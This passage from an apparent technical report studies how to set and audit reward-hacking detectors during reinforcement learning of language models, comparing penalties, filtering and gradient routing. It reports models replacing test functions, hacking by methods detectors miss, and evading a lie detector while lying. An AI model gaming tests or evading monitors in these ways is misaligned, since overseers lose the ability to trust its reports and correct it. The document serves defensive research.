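The easiest labels to get are often for flagged answers, because people may already be reviewing them. Those labels show how many flagged answers are honest, but they don't include any hacks the detector missed. A developer who raised the threshold after each false positive would get no evidence for lowering it again, and each increase would leave more answers unflagged and therefore unreviewed.

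Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2024), in *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback*, studied a similar restriction in document search, where a user can confirm the right document only if the system has retrieved it. Their algorithm still learns a good threshold, but it assumes that examples are drawn independently from one distribution. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) removes that assumption, and *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) covers systems that can decline to answer.

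Labeling a random sample of unflagged answers makes it possible to estimate how many hacks a training gate misses. Suppose people label every answer in the invented gate's top zone and a random 2% of the rest, about 1,970 answers. They would find about 16 hacks among the unflagged ones. Each represents 50 hacks, so the estimate is 800 missed hacks and a recall of 60%, which is correct. Chance could easily move the count by four either way, giving an estimated recall between 55% and 67%.

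Even perfect labels describe answers that the current gate helped to produce. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) analyses predictions that change the outcomes they are meant to predict. It calls a predictor performatively stable if it is the best one for the data that result from using it, and shows when repeated retraining reaches a stable predictor. Roughly, the data must not change too much when the predictor changes slightly.

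A stable predictor isn't necessarily a good one. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) distinguishes stability from achieving the lowest possible loss. In Ward and colleagues' number-puzzle experiment, the penalised model switched to a hack that the detector couldn't detect, so the detector's flags would have given no further reason to adjust a threshold based on them.

Updating the threshold can also cause cycles. Suppose a penalty reduces hacking from 2% of answers to 0.5%. The odds correction then raises the upper threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 on the old scale, which lowers recall. Hacking may then increase the model's average reward again, and the share of hacks rises until the correction lowers the threshold. When using penalties, the developer should be slow to raise the threshold in response to a drop in hacking, because the lower threshold may be what is keeping hacks rare. Filtering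 a fixed dataset does not cause this cycle.

### When the gate can no longer be trusted

Moving a threshold helps only while the scores still carry useful information. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, tested film recommendations on later data, using the number of past ratings as a measure of confidence. Raising the required confidence failed to improve accuracy as often as abstaining at random did. Measures based on recency or on disagreement between models did better. Recalibrating the rating count would not have solved the problem, because it reflected how much data the system had and not whether that data was out of date.

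A developer needs a plan for this situation before the run starts. *SimHack* (2026) recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs on coding problems and found that when hacking starts depends on the training recipe, chance, and the model's initial tendency to hack. Its simulator predicts a range of possible starting times for a recipe, which could help the developer decide when to label more answers, but a schedule fixed in advance could still miss the start of hacking.

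The mildest response is to widen the band. In the hypothetical example, a developer who stops intervening and drops every answer above the lower threshold discards 6,600 answers, 4,900 of them clean, but penalises none. This helps when the detector has begun to flag too much honest work, but does little against hacks that now score below the band. If the fallback is ordinary training, widening the band also removes the deterrent, so the developer should change the fallback at the same time.

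Freezing the gate means leaving the detector and its thresholds unchanged until the developer has checked the labels behind recent updates. This makes sense when the developer suspects that the update rule is at fault, for example because hacks have entered the set of clean reference answers. Training continues, though, so a frozen probe can still go out of date.

Pausing the run prevents further harm to the weights. It also keeps the model's answers from changing while the developer labels a random sample of them, retrains the detector and resets both thresholds. The hardware sits idle during the pause, and the run takes longer. If the developer can't build a detector that works, they can end the run there. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a reward-hacking detector to decide when to stop training Llama2-7B with a standard reward model. Stopping early gave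 better results than either continuing or using the usual method of limiting how far the model moves from its starting point.

Pausing can't remove hacking that the model has already learned. To remove it, the developer has to return to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before the hacking began. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an automated agent that finds where hacking began by comparing answers from early and late checkpoints, because a shortcut may look harmless in a single answer. The agent compares widely spaced checkpoints first and then narrows the range. If hacking never stopped once it began, about six checks would be enough to search 40 checkpoints.

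Restarting with the same gate risks the same failure, but the abandoned part of the run contains examples of hacks the gate missed, which can be used to train a new probe. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from three unmonitored runs, then repeated those runs with the probe in place. Hacking did not take over in any of them, and the probe's scores did not drift. In seven runs with a different data order, the scores fell by 0.32 on average. A developer who returns to a checkpoint may therefore do better to keep the original data order, although the experiment repeated whole runs and did not resume from the middle. The new probe must also be trained on the restored model's activations, which the developer can get by running the saved hacks through that model.

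## Telling wrong interventions from missed cases during a run

Wrong interventions and missed cases need opposite fixes. Raising the upper threshold spares honest answers but lets more hacks through, so a developer who mistakes one problem for the other will make the actual problem worse. The signs of each depend on the action the detector triggers.

| Action | Effect of wrong interventions | Sign | Effect of missed cases | Sign |
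|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalising | The model avoids honest work | Most flagged answers are honest, and the task score falls | The model hacks more often | Hacks turn up among unflagged answers |
| Dropping | The model loses honest examples | Most flagged answers are honest, and the task score stalls | The model hacks more often | Hacks turn up among unflagged answers |
| Routing | The removable parameters learn useful skills | The task score is lower with those parameters off | The kept parameters learn to hack | Hacking continues with the removable parameters off |

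### Symptoms under each action

Penalising honest answers can train a model to stop attempting problems. In the degenerate runs of Wong and colleagues, most answers in some groups had a negative reward, often because of false flags. The detector did not flag a few answers that made no attempt at the problem, and GRPO favoured them because they scored higher than flagged failures. With the fixed penalty, an honest failure that compiles scores 0.5 − 3 = −2.5 if the detector flags it, while unflagged code that does nothing useful scores 0.5. One such answer returned the problem's input and scored 0.45. Others contained only blank space. In one run, correctness and the penalty fell to zero together, so a developer who watched only the penalty would have thought the intervention had worked.

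Dropping may be removing too many honest answers if more groups are left with answers that all have the same reward. This can also happen because the model solves a problem every time or never.

When a developer drops detected hacks but defines a hack too narrowly, missed cases can be hard to see. This happened when Wong and colleagues dropped every answer that counted as a true hack. In one failed run, most of the remaining answers still replaced the tests, and some failed even their own replacement tests. Counting every answer that replaced the tests would have revealed the problem.

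Routing allows a more direct check, because the developer can switch each set of parameters on and off. Ward and colleagues tested their number-puzzle model with both adapters, with only the kept adapter, and with only the removable adapter. By the end of training, the hacking was confined to the removable adapter.

The same comparison can reveal lost skills. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, deleting the removable adapter left the task score about the same (67.0% before and 68.9% after). But in four variants of the coding tests with less familiar prompts, deleting it lowered the task score by 3 to 7 points. Unflagged answers also update the removable adapter, so such a loss doesn't prove that the detector flagged honest answers. The developer still has to check the flagged answers by hand.

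### Checks that do not use the detector

A model's ability to solve a task without hacking is easiest to measure where it cannot hack. Ward and colleagues used a version of the number puzzle without the solution and test files, so the model had nothing to tamper with. Wong and colleagues closed the loophole in their coding environment and removed the leading questions from their medical one.

A low score on such a test can result from either error. Penalties may have discouraged honest work, or hacking may have left little incentive to learn the task. When Ward and colleagues trained with no intervention, the model's score on the clean puzzle fell far below its starting level.

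The developer therefore needs a measure of hacking that doesn't use a detector. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) provides coding tasks with no honest solution, so any answer that passes the tests must be cheating. If a model passed none of 200 such tasks, the developer could be 95% confident that its cheating rate on tasks of that kind is below about 1.5%. A low clean score with little cheating on these tasks suggests wrong interventions, while frequent cheating suggests missed cases, whatever the clean score.

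Impossible tasks reveal only hacks that can pass a test, so they miss flattery and invented facts. A model may also cheat more when it has no honest way to succeed, so its cheating rate on these tasks isn't an estimate of its rate in training.

Measuring only the hacking rate would miss the harm to honest work. Khalifa and colleagues found that changing the prompt suppressed hacking faster than penalties did, but only penalties and filtering preserved the model's ability to solve the puzzle. An overall task score can also mislead. In the biography environment, unmonitored training raised the total score from 0.96 to 1.46, even with detail no longer counting double, while the share of claims that the reference text supported fell from 23% to 11%.

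### Why a falling flagged share is ambiguous

Of the 100,000 answers, the detector flags the 1,690 that score in the invented gate's top zone. Suppose this number falls to about 500 in a later batch of the same size. The drop could mean either that the model has stopped hacking or that the detector now misses its hacks. If the model has stopped, all 100,000 answers are clean, and a false-positive rate of 0.5% produces 500 flags. If the model still hacks in 2,000 answers but every hack now scores in the bottom zone, the 98,000 clean answers produce 490 flags.

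Labelling 400 answers from the bottom zone would distinguish the two cases, since on average it would turn up about eight hacks in the second case and none in the first. Checking the flagged answers wouldn't help to tell them apart, because those answers are all honest in both cases.

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) describes models that reached the second state. The paper trained language models with GRPO against a lie detector and varied the detector's recall. When recall was below about 0.7, the models lied in response to the vast majority of queries. They also evaded the detector with very high probability, so it would have flagged almost none of these lies.

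The flags that disappear can also be false ones. In the low-threshold run by Wong and colleagues that weakened the probe, losing false flags made the probe look more accurate on training answers. In the degenerate runs, the flags stop because the model has stopped attempting the task.

A probe that isn't used in training can help separate these cases. Wong and colleagues trained probes on five of the model's 36 layers and used only the one on layer 22 for the penalty. As the model's activations shifted, probe scores fell on layers 18 and 22, didn't fall on layer 9, and rose slightly on layers 27 and 35. If the training probe stops flagging answers while a probe on a distant layer still flags them, the activations have probably shifted. But all five probes learned from the same data, so they could all miss a hack that never resembled those examples.

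### Auditing all three zones

A stratified audit draws a separate random sample from each zone and scales each result up to the zone's size. Suppose people label 400 answers from each zone of the example gate, which takes about 40 hours at two minutes per answer, and the number of hacks they find in each sample is roughly what random sampling would give on average.

| Zone | Answers | Hacks among 400 labels | Estimated hacks in the zone | 95% range |
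|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1,690 | 284 | 1,200 | 1,120–1,270 |
| Middle | 4,910 | 41 | 503 | 370–670 |
| Bottom | 93,400 | 1 | 234 | 6–1,300 |

Precision in the top zone is 71%, accurate to within about 5 points, so about 29% of the gate's interventions hit honest answers. The number of missed cases in the bottom zone is much less certain, because finding one hack in 400 labels is compatible with anything from about 6 to 1,300 missed cases.

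To estimate recall at the upper threshold, the developer divides the hacks in the top zone by the hacks in all three:

recall = 1,200 / (1,200 + 503 + 234) = 62%

True recall is 60%, but the estimate was accurate by luck. About 28% of such audits would find no hacks in the bottom sample and estimate recall at 70%. Recall would be 70% with 6 hacks in the bottom zone and 40% with 1,300. Each hack found in the bottom sample adds 234 to the estimated total, so a second reader should confirm every one.

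Further labels do most good where they reduce this uncertainty. The standard rule, called optimal allocation, gives each zone labels in proportion to

number of answers × √(p × (1 − p))

where p is the share of hacks in the zone. This rule minimises the error in the total number of hacks. For recall, the developer also multiplies the top zone's figure by one minus the recall and the other zones' figures by the recall. The table compares three ways to spend 1,200 labels on the invented gate.

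| How the labels are spread | Standard error of the recall estimate |
|---|---|
| At random over all answers | 10 points |
| 400 in each zone | 8 points |
| 84 top, 245 middle, 871 bottom | 6 points |

After the audit with 400 labels per zone, 2,000 more labels in the bottom zone would reduce the standard error from 8 points to 4. Labelling every remaining answer in the top zone would hardly change it. A developer who cares mainly about precision should instead use the extra labels in the top zone.

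The rule depends on the shares of hacks, which the developer doesn't know beforehand, but a small first audit can supply rough values. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) proposes two practical ways to approximate the best split, using only the classifier's outputs to form the groups.

*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) compares random and stratified sampling on real data, using a classifier built to detect paragraphs about wages, which were rare in the text. Over 1,000 repeated samples, the average recall estimate was almost exactly right with either method, but stratifying into ten groups reduced the spread of the estimates from 0.034 to 0.014.

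Importance sampling gives each answer its own chance of selection and weights the results to compensate. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020), which deals with rare positives, describes stratified sampling as generally less effective than importance sampling at reducing variance. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) combines the two. If the detector's scores determine the chances of selection in a training gate, either method is likely to miss a new kind of hack that scores near zero, so the developer should reserve some labels for the lowest-scoring answers.

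### Choosing a model by what the detector flags

Developers also use detectors after training, to decide which of several models to deploy. Ward and colleagues illustrated the risk with their number-puzzle models. They imagined a developer who can see the training reward and the hacks the detector catches, but not the true rate of correct solutions. The developer ranks the models by

training reward − 2 × detected hacking rate

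Among models not trained with GRAFT, this rule picks one trained with a penalty. Its detected hacking rate is very low, but it hacks on 28% of answers by methods the detector can't identify.

The formula makes this outcome likely. An undetected hack adds 1 to the total, the same as an honest solution, while a detected hack adds 1 − 2 = −1. On hard puzzles, undetected hacks are also easier to produce than honest solutions. Increasing the multiplier from 2 to 10 would change nothing for a model whose hacks all go undetected.

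A very small audit would have exposed the problem. If 28% of a model's answers are hacks, a random sample of 20 will include at least one about 99.9% of the time. The reader still has to recognise the hack, which here usually meant noticing that the model had removed the check on which numbers it used.

The same pressure exists whenever a developer tunes a training method using the detector's flags. Ward and colleagues used the reward and the detected hacking rate to choose learning rates for GRAFT and the penalty, because a real developer would have no better measures. GRAFT keeps the detector's output out of the reward, but a developer who compares many GRAFT runs this way still selects for models whose hacks go undetected.

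### An experiment that needed its controls

A low hacking rate after training doesn't prove that the detector found the hacks. Ward and colleagues cite a concurrent experiment from 2026 that tried to use routing without labelled answers. The experimenter took about 20 pairs of cheating and honest solutions, averaged the differences between their activations, and used the resulting direction, called a steering vector, to sort new answers. The model, Qwen3-4B, was trained on programming problems where it could replace the test function.

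The experimenter added four ready-made hacks to each batch of about 32 answers for the first 30 steps to make hacking start sooner. Routing by the steering vector then appeared to work perfectly. As a control, the experimenter repeated the run with a direction that separated text about vampires from text about werewolves.

| Direction used for routing | Hacking rate after deletion |
|---|---|
| Hacks versus honest solutions | 0% |
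| Vampires versus werewolves | 0% |
| Random direction | 9.4% |
| No routing | 32.3% |

The unrelated direction worked as well as the real one because the ready-made hacks came from a different source than the model's own answers. The batches contained no honest solutions from that source, so any direction sensitive to the difference in style could pick out the hacks. The random direction did nearly as well. Each test used 32 prompts, so its 9.4% is about three answers.

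The experimenter then removed the ready-made hacks and tested the directions on answers the model had produced itself. The measure was an F-beta score with beta set to 0.5, which combines precision and recall, gives more weight to precision, and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. The best direction made without labels scored 0.45, compared with 0.69 for a direction fitted to the true labels and 0.37 for vampires and werewolves.

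A different use of the example pairs worked somewhat better. The experimenter started two adapters from opposite ends of the hack-versus-honest direction, trained both on every answer, and deleted the one that started at the hacking end. This cut hacking from 52.9% to 19.5% of answers. But when the experimenter reversed the starting points, the deployed model hacked on 22% of answers, only slightly more. So much of the reduction may have come from deleting either half of what the model had learned.

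Shilov and colleagues varied both missed cases and false positives in their experiment with English and Spanish stories, so the write-up is incorrect to state that research on gradient routing had varied only missed cases. The errors in that experiment were random, though, so it doesn't establish how precise a detector of hacks has to be.

### Which error matters more

In experiments, penalties worked better when the detector had high recall. Penalties from low-recall detectors did not reduce hacking in the coding environment, and lying rose sharply as recall fell in the lie-detector experiment. The rise was much smaller when that experiment used DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answer pairs. A likely reason is that missed lies can't multiply in a fixed dataset. The need for high recall may therefore come from reinforcement learning as much as from the penalty.

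Routing was more tolerant of missed cases in experiments with Shilov and colleagues' bilingual models and in GRAFT's toy tasks. This tolerance has limits, which appeared in the addition task when Ward and colleagues swapped the detectable and undetectable hacks.

These results are hard to compare directly. Wong and colleagues raised recall by lowering a threshold, which also increased false positives, so their finding concerns the combined effect. Ward and colleagues lowered recall by ignoring some correct flags at random, which left false positives unchanged. The studies also measured different outcomes. Wong and colleagues mainly counted coding runs that ended in hacking, Ward and colleagues measured hacking rates, and Shilov and colleagues measured how well a model predicted text.

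The recall experiment in the toy tasks comes closest to a direct comparison. Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT and a penalty with the same detectors, and GRAFT led to less hacking at every level of recall. But the design put the penalty at a disadvantage, because they kept it at 2 points throughout after choosing 5 or 10 points for four of the six tasks in their main experiment. When the detector flags one recognisable hack in ten, a 2-point penalty subtracts only 0.2 points per hack on average. Padding an answer with three extra words in the addition task adds 0.3 points, so the hack still increases the model's reward. The 5-point penalty from the main experiment would have subtracted 0.5 points on average, more than the padding adds, though no penalty would have deterred the hacks that the detector never flags.
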